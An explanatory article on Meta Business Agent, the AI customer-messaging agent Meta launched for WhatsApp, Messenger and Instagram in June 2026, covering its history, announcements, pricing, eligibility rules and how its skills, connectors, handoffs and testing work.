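# Meta Business Agent: the paid AI agents for businesses announced in London in June 2026

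## How did businesses use Meta's messaging apps before June 2026?

Meta Business Agent is an AI agent that replies to a business's customers in WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram and can take actions for the business, such as booking an appointment. Meta Platforms, the American company that owns the three apps and Facebook, makes the agent. Meta opened it to businesses worldwide on 3 June 2026 at Conversations, its yearly business messaging event, held in London that year. According to Meta's *Conversations 2026* (2026), getting started was free and paid subscriptions were to follow in the coming months. A week earlier, the company had launched Meta One, its brand for paid subscription plans.

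Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told investors in Meta's *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025) that people had more than 1 billion active threads with business accounts every day, on matters from product questions to customer support. People or simple software wrote most of the businesses' messages in those threads. Meta had also tested the agent before its launch under the name "Business AI", according to Neowin's *Meta rolls out Meta Business Agent globally on WhatsApp, Instagram, and Messenger*.

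### How a business reaches its customers

A customer can start a chat with a business by finding its account and writing to it, or by tapping the button in what Meta calls a click-to-message ad on Facebook or Instagram. The business can also write first, for instance to remind someone of an unfinished order. WhatsApp uses its own technical connections. According to Meta's *Frequently Asked Questions about WhatsApp for Business*, a business cannot use the Messenger Platform to message a customer's WhatsApp number.

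Meta offers businesses two quite different products on WhatsApp. One is the WhatsApp Business app, a free phone app for small firms. It looks like ordinary WhatsApp but adds business features, including a product catalogue, automatic greetings and tools for answering common questions quickly. The owner types most of the replies. The app works with one phone number, and Meta says it can reach hundreds of customers.

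The WhatsApp Business Platform is a set of programming interfaces, with no app of its own, that lets a company's software send and receive WhatsApp messages. According to Meta's *The Difference Between WhatsApp and WhatsApp for Business*, it can connect thousands of staff and bots to customers at once. It can also link chats to the company's sales and customer records. An airline or a bank would use the Platform, but the app would probably be enough for a florist. Meta has charged for each delivered message on the Platform since July 2025. Before that, it charged by the conversation.

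Businesses need programmers to use the Platform. A company without them usually goes to a solution provider, a firm that connects other businesses to the Platform and often sells its own chatbots. According to Meta's *Partners* (2026), a Solution Partner has a credit line with Meta and invoices its clients for their messages. Clients of a Tech Provider, a lower rank, pay Meta for the messages and the provider for everything else. These firms had built businesses on WhatsApp before Meta offered its own AI there, so Meta's agent competes with some of the companies that bring Meta customers.

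### Who may write, and when

WhatsApp limits what businesses may send depending on who wrote last. A template message uses wording that the business has submitted for approval in advance. A business may send one at any time to a customer who has agreed to hear from it. Meta's *Pricing on the WhatsApp Business Platform* (2026) sorts templates into three categories: marketing, utility (order confirmations and other practical notices) and authentication (mainly login codes).

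Free-form replies need no approval, but a business can send them only within the customer service window, which is the 24 hours after the customer's most recent message or call. A free-form reply from a person, or from AI supplied by a company other than Meta, is a service message. Since 1 July 2026, replies from Meta's own agent platform have been a separate category with its own price. Before the 2026 changes, the distinction would have made little difference to what a business paid, because all free-form replies were free in an older version of Meta's *Pricing on the WhatsApp Business Platform*.

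Meta gives an example of an exchange that uses most of these kinds of message in under an hour. A shop sends a marketing template to remind a shopper about an abandoned basket. The shopper asks whether the item comes in a size Small, which opens the window, and the shop answers. The shopper then asks about white, and the shop answers again. The shopper wants to pay but has an expired card, so an employee helps. The exchange ends with an order confirmation, which is a utility template.

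In Meta's version, its agent answers the questions about size and colour and then passes the chat to the employee, a step called a handoff. In 2025, a person or another company's chatbot would have written both answers, which would have been service messages. If the shopper had stopped replying after asking about white, the shop could have followed up freely for a day, but after that it would have needed another template.

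### Chatbots and agents

Businesses had used software to answer customers on WhatsApp for years before Meta's agent, and much of it was rule-based. A rule-based chatbot follows a prewritten script. It shows buttons or looks for keywords, and each one leads to a fixed reply, so the business knows every sentence the bot can send. If the shopper types "size", the bot sends the size chart. It can say whether the white shirt is in stock in a Small only if its author built that branch. When a shopper asks something the author did not foresee, the bot repeats the menu or the shopper waits for a human.

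A chatbot built on a language model writes a new reply to each message. The model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text how to continue a passage, and the business gives it material such as a catalogue, opening hours and a returns policy. It can handle a question that is misspelled or mixes two languages, even if nobody has scripted an answer for that case. But nobody checks the reply before the customer reads it, and the model can state a wrong price in fluent, plausible prose.

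Language models process text as tokens, which are often parts of words, and companies that sell access to models commonly charge for each token the model reads or writes. A one-line answer can use many more tokens than it has words, because the model may first have to read its instructions, the product information and the earlier chat. Meta points out that a business using another company's AI on WhatsApp typically pays twice, once to the AI supplier for this processing and once for delivery of the message.

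An agent, in the stricter sense of the word, can also take actions. The model behind it can call other software, read the result and choose the next step. In the white shirt example, it could check the stock, set a shirt aside, send a payment link and record the order. Meta ties this ability to act to connections with other software, and names Shopify, which runs online shops, and Zendesk, which manages customer-service requests. Mistakes can then do more harm, because an agent that gets the refund rule wrong may already have paid the refund, where a chatbot would only have misinformed the customer.

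Companies use the word "agent" more loosely. In customer service it has long meant a human employee, and Meta was calling its AI an agent when the AI did little more than answer questions.

### Business AI from 2024 to May 2026

At the Conversations event in São Paulo in June 2024, Meta announced that it was training AI to answer the questions businesses receive most often on WhatsApp (Meta, 2024). Zuckerberg's larger aim, according to Meta's *New Ways for Businesses to Do More with Messaging*, was for any business to be able to quickly set up an agent to talk to customers, provide support and help with sales. The first step was a test with selected users of the WhatsApp Business app, who would be able to turn on AI in their customer chats. Meta also promised them help with making ads and was considering an AI that would explain the app's features.

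In September 2024, Meta extended its English-language business AIs to thousands of businesses that ran click-to-message ads on WhatsApp and Messenger (Meta, 2024). These businesses were a sensible group to start with because an advertiser has already paid for each person who opens a chat and loses that money if nobody answers.

Two months later, on 19 November 2024, Meta confirmed that it had hired Clara Shih to lead a new group building AI tools for businesses, as Xinhua's *Meta hires Salesforce's AI chief to lead new business AI group* (2024) reported. Shih had been chief executive of Salesforce AI, the AI arm of a large American maker of sales and customer-service software. More than 200 million businesses used Meta's apps to reach consumers at the time, according to Silicon Republic's *Meta hires Salesforce AI lead as head of new business AI group* (2024). For the senior posts, Shih chose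 Meta veterans from business messaging, Marketplace (Facebook's section for buying and selling) and Workplace (Meta's product for companies' internal communication), according to Huang's *Meta’s Open-Source AI Prepares to Go to Market*.

Meta's early product page *Business AIs helping you handle WhatsApp chats at scale* describes a language-model chatbot that could hand chats over to staff. The AI drew on what the business had already put on Meta's apps, including its product catalogue. The owner could add return policies, promotion codes and links, name topics for the AI to avoid, and choose which chats and contacts to leave to it and which to keep for staff. The AI could recommend a shirt, but the page describes no way for it to check a shop's order system.

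The first test markets for this version were Mexico and the Philippines. At its 2025 Conversations event in Miami, Meta said more businesses in Mexico would soon get access. Meta's *Conversations 2025* (2025) also mentions an AI that would recommend products on a business's website and then follow up with the customer in WhatsApp. By October, Meta had opened Business AI to all eligible businesses in the two countries, on WhatsApp in Mexico and on Messenger in the Philippines. It was also starting to let US merchants add the AI to their websites. Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, reported "millions of conversations" since July.

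That autumn, Shih said in Retail TouchPoints' *Meta Debuts Customizable AI Agent to Help Brands Close the Sale* that small businesses in particular felt overwhelmed by the number of tools they had to combine, and that Meta wanted to simplify this. She left before the wider release. Bloomberg Law's *Meta’s Chief Revenue Officer Exits in Broad Leadership Reshuffle* reported her departure on 18 November 2025, almost exactly a year after she was hired, and said she had decided to step back after the unexpected death of her father.

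The rollout sped up after that. On 28 January, Li said in Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2026) that people and Business AIs were having over 1 million conversations a week, and cited good early traction in Mexico and the Philippines. Meta had yet to turn the product from a chatbot into an agent. Li said the company planned during 2026 to extend it from answering questions, about product availability for example, to helping people "get things done right within WhatsApp".

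Three months later the weekly count of conversations had passed 10 million. In Meta's *First Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), on 29 April, Li compared this with 1 million at the start of the year, and Zuckerberg also described tenfold growth. During the same quarter, Meta had brought Business AI to small and medium-sized businesses across Latin America and in Indonesia on WhatsApp, and to Messenger in Asia-Pacific. Much of the growth must have come from giving more businesses access, but the totals do not separate that from heavier use by businesses that already had it. They also do not show how many conversations ended with a satisfied customer or a sale.

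Business AI's ten million conversations a week came to about 1.4 million a day, while Zuckerberg had cited more than 1 billion daily threads in October. Threads and conversations may not be the same unit, so the comparison is rough, but either way Business AI was taking part in well under one percent of the traffic.

In April, Zuckerberg still called Business AI an early version. Meta had just released Muse Spark, the first model from its new research division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Zuckerberg said product teams had been making prototypes with Meta's older models or other companies' models, and could now build on a strong model of Meta's own. The researchers' two goals were business agents and personal agents. Zuckerberg was vague about timing and said there were not many agents on the market that you would want to give to your mother. Business AI was free for most businesses, but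 Li expected Meta to work towards charging for it in the longer term.

In May 2026, Meta launched Business AI on WhatsApp for small businesses in India, its last big launch before London. An eligible business could set it up without programming by opening the Tools tab of the WhatsApp Business app, choosing "Your Business AI" and following a few guided steps. According to Meta's *Introducing Business AI on WhatsApp for Small Businesses in India* (2026), the AI could answer questions at any hour in all native Indian languages, recommend products, collect potential customers' details and book appointments. The owner could take over a chat, change how the AI worked or switch it off. Meta said payments inside the chat through UPI, India's instant-transfer system, would start "soon".

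Meta also quotes two Indian owners who had tried it. Gunveen Kaur of The Purple Sunset, a gift business that had been struggling with 60 to 70 customer queries a day, reported six or seven orders a day through the AI and a 40 percent rise in sales. Tuba Siddiqui of Soil Concept, which makes plant-based personal care products, had been losing customers who wrote late at night and said the conversion rate had since reached 80 to 90 percent. Meta chose both owners for its launch announcement, and neither's results come with a comparison group. If Kaur's business was still getting about as many queries, the AI was turning roughly one in ten into an order. Siddiqui's conversion rate is hard to judge without knowing which chats it counts.

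## What did Meta announce in London on 3 June 2026?

Meta launched Meta Business Agent worldwide the month after it launched in India. The company's Conversations conference ran for two days at Central Hall Westminster, with keynotes, workshops and partner sessions, according to Meta's *Developers videos*. Zuckerberg spoke by video.

Much of what Meta announced in London was wider access to an existing product, Business AI, which it renamed Meta Business Agent. Meta (2026) used the new name for the old version too, writing that more than one million businesses were "already using a Meta Business Agent" on WhatsApp and Messenger. Reuters' *Meta enters enterprise AI race with new business agent* (2026) describes what those businesses had as earlier chatbot versions. Meta also announced an extension to Instagram, a morning briefing for owners, a platform for larger businesses and a way to find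 businesses through WhatsApp's search bar, though only some of this worked on the day.

### The agent, worldwide and on Instagram

Meta said it was expanding the agent "to businesses of all sizes globally". An owner could have it running within minutes, replying in the customer's language and the business's tone. It would answer questions about the business, recommend products from the catalogue, book appointments, work out which enquiries were worth pursuing and close sales. The owner would decide when staff stepped in. Business AI could already do all of this in India in May, except close sales.

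Reports differ on how global the launch was. WABetaInfo, a site that tracks new WhatsApp features, found no restrictions. Its *Meta introduces AI Business Agent for WhatsApp worldwide* (2026) says businesses of any size could use the agent with the latest version of the WhatsApp Business app for Android or iOS. But a day after the event, WhatsApp Business was still offering it to "eligible businesses in select markets", with more to follow (*Grow your business with an AI agent that responds like you*).

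That page may have been out of date. But India TV News' *WhatsApp launches Meta Business Agent in India* (2026) reported the Indian launch on 8 July, five weeks after the London announcement, even though India already had the earlier version. Most likely, the rollout started on 3 June and some businesses got the agent later than others.

Meta's post has a waitlist only for the features that help the business owner, such as the morning briefing, and gives a separate link for activating the agent itself. Stuff (2026), a South African technology site, seems to have confused the two when it told readers a week after the event that they would have to queue for the agent.

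The extension to Instagram was new, and Meta presented it as available that day. The agent answers Instagram direct messages, according to *Meta's AI agent for WhatsApp Business is now available globally* (Mehta, 2026). This matters most to shops and creators who sell to their followers on Instagram and had no Meta agent to answer the resulting messages.

### The morning briefing

The briefing is for the business's owner rather than its customers. Because the agent reads and answers the chats, it can also summarise those that came in overnight and point out patterns in them. Meta was offering the briefing first to a limited group of businesses that used Messenger, Instagram Pro, the WhatsApp Business app or Meta Business Suite (its tool for managing Facebook and Instagram accounts), and others could join the waitlist. Mehta describes the feature as a test.

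Meta's largest promise was that the agent would in future help to "fully run all your daily operations", with examples such as market research, product insights, links to calendar tools and intelligence on competitors. Meta gave no date for any of these. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, was one of the few outlets to clearly separate these plans from the features businesses could already use.

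### The agent platform

The Meta Business Agent Platform is for larger businesses that want to build and customise their own version of the agent. Meta said the platform connected to hundreds of outside systems, including Shopify, Zendesk and the Asian shopping site Shopee, so that the agent could act in them for the business. Meta also promised controls, guardrails and measurement. Reuters understood the platform as a way to build agents that manage operations outside Meta's apps, but Meta described them in its post as "starting within the messaging apps" that customers already use.

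Meta's pricing page for developers lists the platform's launch date as 1 July 2026, four weeks after the event. The post introduces the platform in the present tense, as though it were ready, while Mehta wrote more accurately that Meta "is building" it.

Lars Maat, a Dutch marketing specialist, watched live demonstrations in which agents answered support tickets, checked stock in real time and took users through checkout in a single WhatsApp chat. Maat used to build Messenger bots and knows the difficulties, and his account, Search Engine Land's *Meta Business Agents are here. Marketers should pay attention* (2026), is enthusiastic. However, Meta chose the demonstrations, and the stock check relied on the kind of connection that larger businesses could not set up for themselves until July.

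Meta excludes businesses of any size from the platform if they work in certain sectors, including finance, government, health, alcohol and gambling.

### Finding businesses in WhatsApp

Meta promised that people would "soon" be able to find a business by typing its name in WhatsApp's search bar, or by sharing its phone number or contact card in a chat with friends. Maat adds that the recipient could start a conversation with the business in one tap and, if it is a restaurant, ask for directions in the same chat.

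PPC Land suggested that WhatsApp might become a lightweight directory, bringing in customers whom a business had not reached through advertising. The announcement doesn't go that far, because people must already know a business's name to type it, and Meta described no way to search for, say, a nearby plumber. Shared contact cards seem more likely to bring in new customers, because they come with a friend's recommendation. Meta addressed the promise to businesses "powered by a Meta Business Agent", which gives businesses a reason to choose its agent over another company's.

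### Free or paid?

Meta said in its post that "getting started is free" and that businesses would get the agent through paid subscriptions "in the coming months". Some coverage reported that access was through paid subscriptions but left out the delay. Social Media Today quoted Meta's sentence on the timing and correctly concluded that businesses would soon need to pay.

*Meta sells AI agent for businesses in push to monetise service*, a Bloomberg report by Wagner, contradicts the post more directly. It cites a company spokesperson as saying that Meta would begin charging some customers that same Wednesday. Larger businesses would pay for tokens and smaller ones would need a subscription. The next day, a story from TheStreet, published by the Miami Herald as *Mark Zuckerberg unveils AI agent pricing for Meta stock investors*, reported this as having already happened.

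Meta's later pricing page shows that larger businesses were not yet paying by the token on 3 June. The agent platform opened on 1 July, and Meta charged nothing for the agent's messages there until 1 August. Outlook Business, drawing on a CNBC report, also described access for large companies as free in early July.

The spokesperson declined to tell Bloomberg which subscription tier would include the agent for small businesses. Deep News' *Meta Targets Business AI Agent Market in Push for Revenue Diversification* placed it in Meta One, while Mehta named some tiers of a WhatsApp Business Premium subscription. Meta could hardly have required a subscription to start using the agent without saying which one a business had to buy. The spokesperson may have meant that Meta was putting the agent on sale but would bill businesses later. On 3 June, then, a business could start for free, and Meta had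 announced that it intended to charge.

### A billion people or a billion threads

Meta changed one of its figures within hours of the announcement. The first version, which survives in copies, said that "a billion people already connect with businesses" on WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram every day. At 1:40 pm Pacific time (9:40 pm in London), Meta changed this to more than one billion active threads with businesses every day, explaining in a note that the update reflected the latest statistics. WhatsApp's version of the announcement also has the corrected figure.

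The two claims are different. Someone who writes to a bakery, a hairdresser and an airline on the same day has three threads, so a billion threads could come from far fewer than a billion people. Meta's post does not define an "active" thread. Zuckerberg had already given investors the same statistic in October 2025.

The correction came too late for much of the coverage. PPC Land repeated the figure of a billion people on 4 June, as did TheStreet, which also described "a billion-person addressable market".

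Outlets repeated Meta's count of one million businesses but described it differently. Meta wrote that the businesses were using the agent, whereas Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg wants Meta agents to "run your whole business"* reported that more than a million had signed up, after tests in India, Mexico and Brazil. Signing up is a much lower bar than using the agent. Meta also told businesses that they could multiply their output by 10 or 100, but gave no measurements to support this.

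### What Zuckerberg and Gleit wanted from it

Zuckerberg told the London audience that he had predicted a few years earlier that every business would have an AI agent, just as it has an email address, a website and social media accounts. *Meta推出AI客服代理 欲激活旗下应用千亿美元商业潜力* (2026), from the Chinese news service 财联社, reports that this was happening faster than he had expected. Quartz (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that he also said the agent would take on more work as Meta's models advanced and "eventually help you run your whole business". Headlines favoured the quoted words, but the aim depended on models that Meta did not yet have.

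Naomi Gleit, Meta's head of product, told Reuters at the conference, "This is definitely an enterprise play," meaning that Meta wanted to sell AI to companies as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do. She wanted the agent to complete payments, process bookings and place orders, which the older rule-based bots could not do. But a spokesperson told Bloomberg the same day that the agent's main function was chatting with customers, so Gleit was describing the product's future more than what most businesses would get that week.

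Gleit's plans extended beyond the messaging apps. A new team called Enterprise Solutions would send engineers to work in large customers' offices and write custom code for them, as Anthropic and other AI companies already do. The team, formed in a recent company-wide reorganisation around AI, was concentrating on the new business agents but also working on AI products for companies' internal tasks.

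She was also trying to merge the agents Meta had built separately, including its user support bot and an assistant for advertisers that had launched worldwide in May. She said small businesses kept telling her they wanted one place to do everything. Clara Shih had given much the same reason for Business AI the previous autumn.

Alice Newton-Rex, WhatsApp's head of product, expected the agent to greatly speed up the growth of Meta's existing paid messaging business, 财联社 reported. Paid messaging had so far helped companies reach customers, and she now wanted to help them handle the resulting conversations efficiently and in large numbers.

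Meta's shares rose more than 3 percent in morning trading, according to Reuters, which does not attribute the rise to the agent. The timing is consistent with a link, because Bloomberg Tax's *Meta Sells AI Agent for Businesses in Push to Monetize Service* (2026) is time-stamped 9:40 am in New York, ten minutes after the market opened. Investors who read Bloomberg that morning would have believed that Meta was already charging for the agent.

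### What Meta had delivered by December 2026

According to the solution provider 360dialog, the agent platform opened first in Brazil and reached the EU in mid-July. 360dialog later noted that the regional restriction no longer appeared to apply. This is hard to confirm because 360dialog's *Meta Business Agent Eligibility* states that Meta requires a business to be in an authorised country but doesn't publish a list of those countries.

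Meta's payment requirement further delayed some companies. From 1 August, Meta delivered the platform's agent messages only for businesses with a payment method on file, except in tests with chosen contacts. Until 8 September, the only method was a credit line with Meta, which not every business qualifies for. So for more than five weeks, a company without a credit line could not use the agent with the general public.

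Meta announced "new AI-focused subscription plans" on 15 September, according to Ammon News' *Meta now lets AI agents handle the boring parts of WhatsApp Business* (2026), but the article does not specify whether the plans are for businesses.

On 28 September, Meta started Meta Enterprise Platform, an effort to help businesses use AI to grow, and named Chirantan "CJ" Desai to lead it as Chief Enterprise Platform Officer (Meta, 2026).

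The table gives the position on 5 December 2026.

| Item | Status on 3 June 2026 | Delivery by 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent for businesses worldwide | Available, free to start; WhatsApp's product page still said "select markets" | WABetaInfo reported a worldwide rollout; India TV News reported the Indian launch on 8 July |
| Agent on Instagram | Available | Delivered on 3 June |
| Morning briefing and chat insights | Selected businesses; waitlist for others | No report of a general release |
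| Market research, calendar links and competitor intelligence | Promised, without a date | No report of a release |
| Agent platform for larger businesses | Announced but not yet open | Opened on 1 July, with Brazil first and the EU in mid-July |
| Finding businesses through WhatsApp search | Promised "soon" | India TV News reported it in India on 8 July |
| Paid access | Promised "in the coming months" | Token charges for larger businesses from 1 August; card payments from 8 September; new AI subscription plans on 15 September, with no confirmed link to the agent |

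## How does the agent answer customers and act for a business?

The agent comes in two forms. A small business switches on a ready-made agent, without a programmer, in the app where it already chats with customers. A larger business builds its own version on the agent platform and can let it use the company's other software, for example to look up an order.

Meta's overview of the platform is brief, but several solution providers have published longer guides. These firms sell their own products, so their technical notes are more useful than their advice on which product to buy.

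### The ready-made agent

To set up the agent on WhatsApp, the owner opens the Tools tab of the WhatsApp Business app, selects Meta Business Agent, authenticates and taps Confirm. The agent then learns from the business's Facebook Page, website and past chats, according to WhatsApp Business. The owner can add a catalogue, price lists, documents and photos, and write instructions about tone.

WABetaInfo reports that owners can withhold their past chats from the agent. The agent then starts without examples of how the business talks to customers and may take longer to give good answers. After launch, when the owner takes over a chat, the agent uses what the owner writes to improve later replies. Meta does not explain how, but it seems more likely that the agent stores facts and examples than that Meta retrains a model for every business.

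Before launch, the owner can message the agent in a test mode, as a customer would, and rewrite any wrong reply. According to Meta, the owner can keep correcting replies in live chats. The owner also chooses whom the agent answers (everyone, only new customers, or only people who come from ads) and which topics it should leave to a person. Turning the agent on pauses the app's older automations, such as away messages and keyword replies, until the agent leaves the chat, according to 360dialog's *Meta Business Agent complete guide for WhatsApp API users*.

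It is less clear how much this version can do beyond chatting. Meta advertised booking in June but left calendar links for later, and its setup instructions for the app don't mention connecting a booking system. "Booking" may therefore mean that the agent agrees a time with the customer and the owner writes it in the diary. Meta also claims less about sales in its guide for small businesses than in the announcement. The guide says the agent moves the conversation forward "so you can jump in when it's time to close a sale".

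| | Ready-made agent | Agent platform |
|---|---|---|
| Intended for | Small businesses | Larger businesses with programmers or a solution provider |
| Setup | A few taps in the app | Several steps through programming interfaces |
| Sources of knowledge | Facebook Page, past chats, website, catalogue, documents and photos | Business details, FAQs, websites, files and catalogue |
| Actions in the business's own software | No documented way to connect it | Yes, through connectors |
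| Whom it answers | Everyone, new customers or people from ads | Everyone, or up to 20 chosen phone numbers |
| Testing | Test chat with corrections | Test messages, a limited live trial and automatic scoring |
| Payment | Free allowance, then a subscription | By the token |

The platform's documented sources don't include past chats, so a larger business has to write down much of what a small shop's agent learns from old conversations.

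### Which businesses qualify for the platform

The business needs a WhatsApp number on the Cloud API, the version of the WhatsApp Business Platform that Meta hosts. A number that runs only in the phone app does not qualify. The business can connect directly or through a solution provider. It must also pass Meta's trust and verification checks, and WhatsApp must not have restricted or banned the account or its owner.

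Meta excludes seven trades:

- finance
- government
- health
- alcohol
- gambling
- over-the-counter drugs
- matrimony services

All other trades qualify, but the business must have set a valid category on its WhatsApp profile. If a company works in several fields, that category determines whether it qualifies, according to 360dialog. A supermarket that also sells wine could therefore presumably use the agent. Meta's overview gives no reasons for the exclusions, though most of the seven excluded trades are heavily regulated.

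Older guides can mislead businesses about whether they qualify. Meta used to list the permitted trades and countries, but its overview, updated on 22 July, listed the exclusions instead. The solution provider Jelou still had a list of permitted trades and countries in a guide that it partly rechecked on 21 August, beginning with the car trade, packaged consumer goods and professional services. A business missing from that list may well qualify.

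The country rule depends on where the business is based, not where its customers live. There is no public list of countries, so a business has to have its software query Meta's eligibility check for its phone number. The check returns a yes or no and now gives a reason for a no, according to 360dialog's *1. Check Eligibility*. A company can run it before accepting any terms. A number can later lose its eligibility, so a company with many numbers would do well to repeat the check.

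Each WhatsApp number can have only one AI product. Meta's own ready-made agent counts as one, according to *Meta Business Agent*, a guide from Zernio, which sells developers access to WhatsApp. If a number works in both the phone app and the Platform, its owner must disconnect the ready-made agent before using the Platform version.

### Accepting the terms and creating the agent

Someone with access to the business that owns the WhatsApp account must accept Meta's Business AI terms in WhatsApp Manager, Meta's website for managing these accounts. Until then, Meta rejects nearly every request to the agent's interfaces. A solution provider acting for a client must also accept Meta's terms for Tech Providers. It can do most of the later work for the client but cannot accept terms on the client's behalf or attach the client's payment method.

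The company's software, or the provider's, then sends a single request to create the agent. Meta takes about a minute to prepare it. The agent does not answer anyone yet, but the business can start giving it information.

### What the agent knows

The business first fills in a form with six fields: a description, contact details, returns, delivery, payment methods and how to buy. Opening hours go under contact details. The business cannot add fields, so other information has to go elsewhere, such as in an FAQ.

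Each FAQ pairs one question with one answer. The agent looks up each pair separately, so an answer that says "see above" doesn't work. According to 360dialog's *3. Configure your Agent*, having more than a few hundred FAQs makes it harder for the agent to pick the right one.

The business can also give the agent web addresses, and Meta's software then collects text from those pages. Meta may report that it finished reading a site but found nothing useful there, in which case the business has to choose more specific pages or write the facts as FAQs.

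A business can give the agent files of up to 100 megabytes each, including PDFs, Word documents, images and spreadsheets. However, 360dialog found that the agent runs into errors when reading CSV files, a common spreadsheet format, or tables inside PDFs. This is a serious gap because many businesses keep their prices in tables. The business can also connect its product catalogue so the agent can refer to particular products in its replies.

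The agent can read only some of what customers send. In November, 360dialog said the agent could read images and transcripts of voice notes, but not videos, documents or other audio files. A customer can therefore get a relevant answer to a photo of a damaged parcel, but will have to paste in the order number if it is in a PDF invoice.

### How it should behave

The business controls the agent's tone, priorities and working methods through skills, which Meta now calls "agent instructions". A skill has a short title, a description of when it applies and instructions of up to 20,000 characters. For example, a furniture shop could write a skill for returns in which the agent asks for the order number, checks the purchase date and then explains the options.

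The model uses a skill's description to decide whether the skill is relevant, and it follows skills literally. If two skills each give it a first step for delivery questions, it can send duplicate or inconsistent replies. 360dialog therefore recommends putting all the steps for one situation in a single skill.

Meta automatically reviews each skill before the agent uses it. It most often blocks skills that ask for sensitive personal data, such as a date of birth or a national ID number. Meta still saves a blocked skill and confirms that it was created, so a programmer who doesn't check its status may assume it is working.

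Skills can also set limits. In 360dialog's example, a shop tells the agent to answer only from the material provided, never to invent prices or stock, and to pass the chat to a person if it can't answer. A language model may still fail to follow these instructions. The business can also list exact phrases that the agent must never use, but the list won't block paraphrases.

The business can also describe when the agent should send something other than plain text, such as up to three reply buttons, a list of up to ten options, a video or a map location. The agent fills in the contents when it sends the message.

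### How it acts in other software

A connector gives the agent the address of an outside system and a way to log in. The business defines tools within the connector, and each tool performs one operation, such as checking an order or creating a booking. The model uses a tool's name and description to decide when to use it, and uses the conversation to work out what information to send. A vague description is the most common reason the agent uses a tool at the wrong time or not at all.

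Tools can read records and, if the business's system permits it, change or delete them. Jelou gives the examples of checking an identity and creating a payment request. Each extra tool adds to what the agent can do without asking anyone, and Jelou advises businesses to connect only the tools the agent needs.

The business can choose not to have the model handle some of the information. It can have Meta fill in the customer's WhatsApp number automatically, so the agent doesn't need to ask for it. This is also safer than letting customers type a number, since someone could enter another person's number and ask about their order. For systems where each customer has an account, Meta can store the customer's login credentials and attach them to later requests.

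Meta advertised hundreds of connected systems in June, but 360dialog's instructions require the business to define each connector itself, much as it would for any other programming interface. Meta plans to support MCP, a common standard for linking AI models to outside tools, but does not yet. Connecting an unusual booking system therefore still requires a programmer.

The business's software can also send the agent an event when something happens, such as a payment clearing, with a description and some data. The agent then writes to the customer about it. The customer must already have a conversation with the business, and the agent must be in charge of that conversation when the event arrives. If an employee has taken over, the event fails, and the business needs another way to tell the customer.

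If a customer stops replying, the agent can send a follow-up without an event to trigger it. The business sets the message and chooses one of seven intervals, from five minutes to 24 hours. The longest matches the customer service window, after which WhatsApp normally requires a template.

### Handing a chat to a person

When the business turns the agent on, it answers first in every chat within its audience. The business's own software receives copies of the messages from customers and the agent, but stays on standby. An employee can take over at any time by sending a message.

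The agent also hands over by itself when it has low confidence in its answer, when it detects what Meta calls an integrity violation, or when the customer asks for a person. 360dialog's guides differ on whether a business can prevent this. The complete guide, citing Meta's settings reference, describes the handoff setting as choosing between the business's own customer notice and a standard one. But in 360dialog's *Models*, a copy of the interface's technical definitions, the same setting turns handoff on or off. A business that depends on either behaviour should test it.

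The choice of notice matters to businesses with customers in several languages, because Meta translates the standard notice but the agent cannot translate a business's own.

After a handoff, the agent stops answering that chat until the business gives it back, so the customer gets no reply if nobody is watching the inbox. Meta can include an AI-written summary of the conversation in the handoff notice it sends the business, according to 360dialog's *Webhooks*, but in November 360dialog was not yet forwarding these notices to its clients. When an employee hands the chat back, the agent has lost the earlier context.

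### An appointment and a complaint

Suppose a chain of garages has set up the agent and connected its booking system. The chain has written one skill for bookings and another that sends complaints to staff. A customer asks about having a car serviced on Saturday.

| What happens | Which component acts |
|---|---|
| The customer's question reaches the agent, and the garage's software gets a copy | WhatsApp Business Platform |
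| The agent recognises a booking request and finds the steps to follow | The language model, using the booking skill |
| The agent asks for Saturday's free times and gets back 10:00 and 14:30 | The connector's search tool and the garage's booking system |
| The customer sees the two times as buttons and taps 10:00 | An interactive message |
| The agent requests the appointment, with the customer's phone number filled in by Meta, and the garage records it | The connector's booking tool and the garage's booking system |
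| The agent confirms the time | The language model |
| The customer complains that a mechanic scratched the door last time, and the agent decides to hand over | The language model, using the complaints skill |
| The customer receives a notice, and control moves to the garage's software | Meta's handoff system |
| An employee reads the chat and replies | A person, in the garage's inbox |

The appointment exists only because the booking system recorded it. If the agent wrote "You're booked for 10:00" without using the tool, the customer would see the same message but arrive on Saturday to find no booking.

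The complaints skill is also necessary because a complaint is not one of the three situations in which the agent hands over automatically. Without the skill, the agent might try to settle the complaint itself unless the customer asked for a manager.

A dental practice could not use the platform for the same purpose, because Meta excludes health businesses. A single garage using the ready-made agent could get help with the first question, but Meta's documentation doesn't describe a way for that agent to look up free times in an outside booking system.

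### Testing and launch

The business can begin by sending the agent test messages through the API. Meta returns the agent's reply and, if the agent hands over the conversation or doesn't answer, the reason. Zernio says these tests incur no token charges.

The business next tests the agent on WhatsApp itself, using an allowlist of up to 20 phone numbers that the agent may answer. 360dialog's *5. Go live* recommends reading the replies, tracing the odd ones and revising the skills and FAQs. For each reply, Meta provides a record of the model's steps, including what it sent to each tool and what came back. A programmer can use this record to see whether a wrong answer about stock came from the model or from the shop's own system.

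Meta also offers automatic evaluation, because twenty people will not ask everything that thousands of customers might. Each test case describes a situation for a simulated customer and can include criteria the agent must meet. A language model then scores the conversation from 1 to 5, groups the failures and suggests changes. This makes it easy to repeat the same tests after editing a skill. The scores are still one model's ratings of another's output, and a high average can hide a few serious mistakes, so the business should read the worst conversations itself.

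Before launch, the business can set a budget in tokens or replies for a period of one to 30 days. If it sets none, usage is unlimited. According to Zernio, an agent that uses up its budget finishes the current reply, then hands the conversation to a person until the period allows more use. A budget that is too low could send many chats to staff on the busiest day of the month.

To launch, the business changes the agent's audience from the allowlist to everyone and makes sure it has a payment method on file. Switching the agent off stops it in all chats, but switching it back on restores it only in new ones. Staff would have to finish the old conversations, so the switch may not suit a brief pause.

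After launch, Meta reports how many conversations the agent replied in at least once, how many chats are still waiting for staff after a handoff, and how often each tool failed. The conversation count includes those that ended badly, so a business that wants to know whether customers got what they needed has to measure that separately.

### Does the platform work beyond WhatsApp?

Meta said in the June announcement that the platform worked alongside the WhatsApp Business Platform and that "we support Messenger and Instagram as well". But the overview that Meta updated in July describes only a WhatsApp agent, and its requirements all concern WhatsApp accounts and numbers. 360dialog's complete guide, based on Meta pages that 360dialog checked as late as 21 September, still describes the platform as documented only for WhatsApp.

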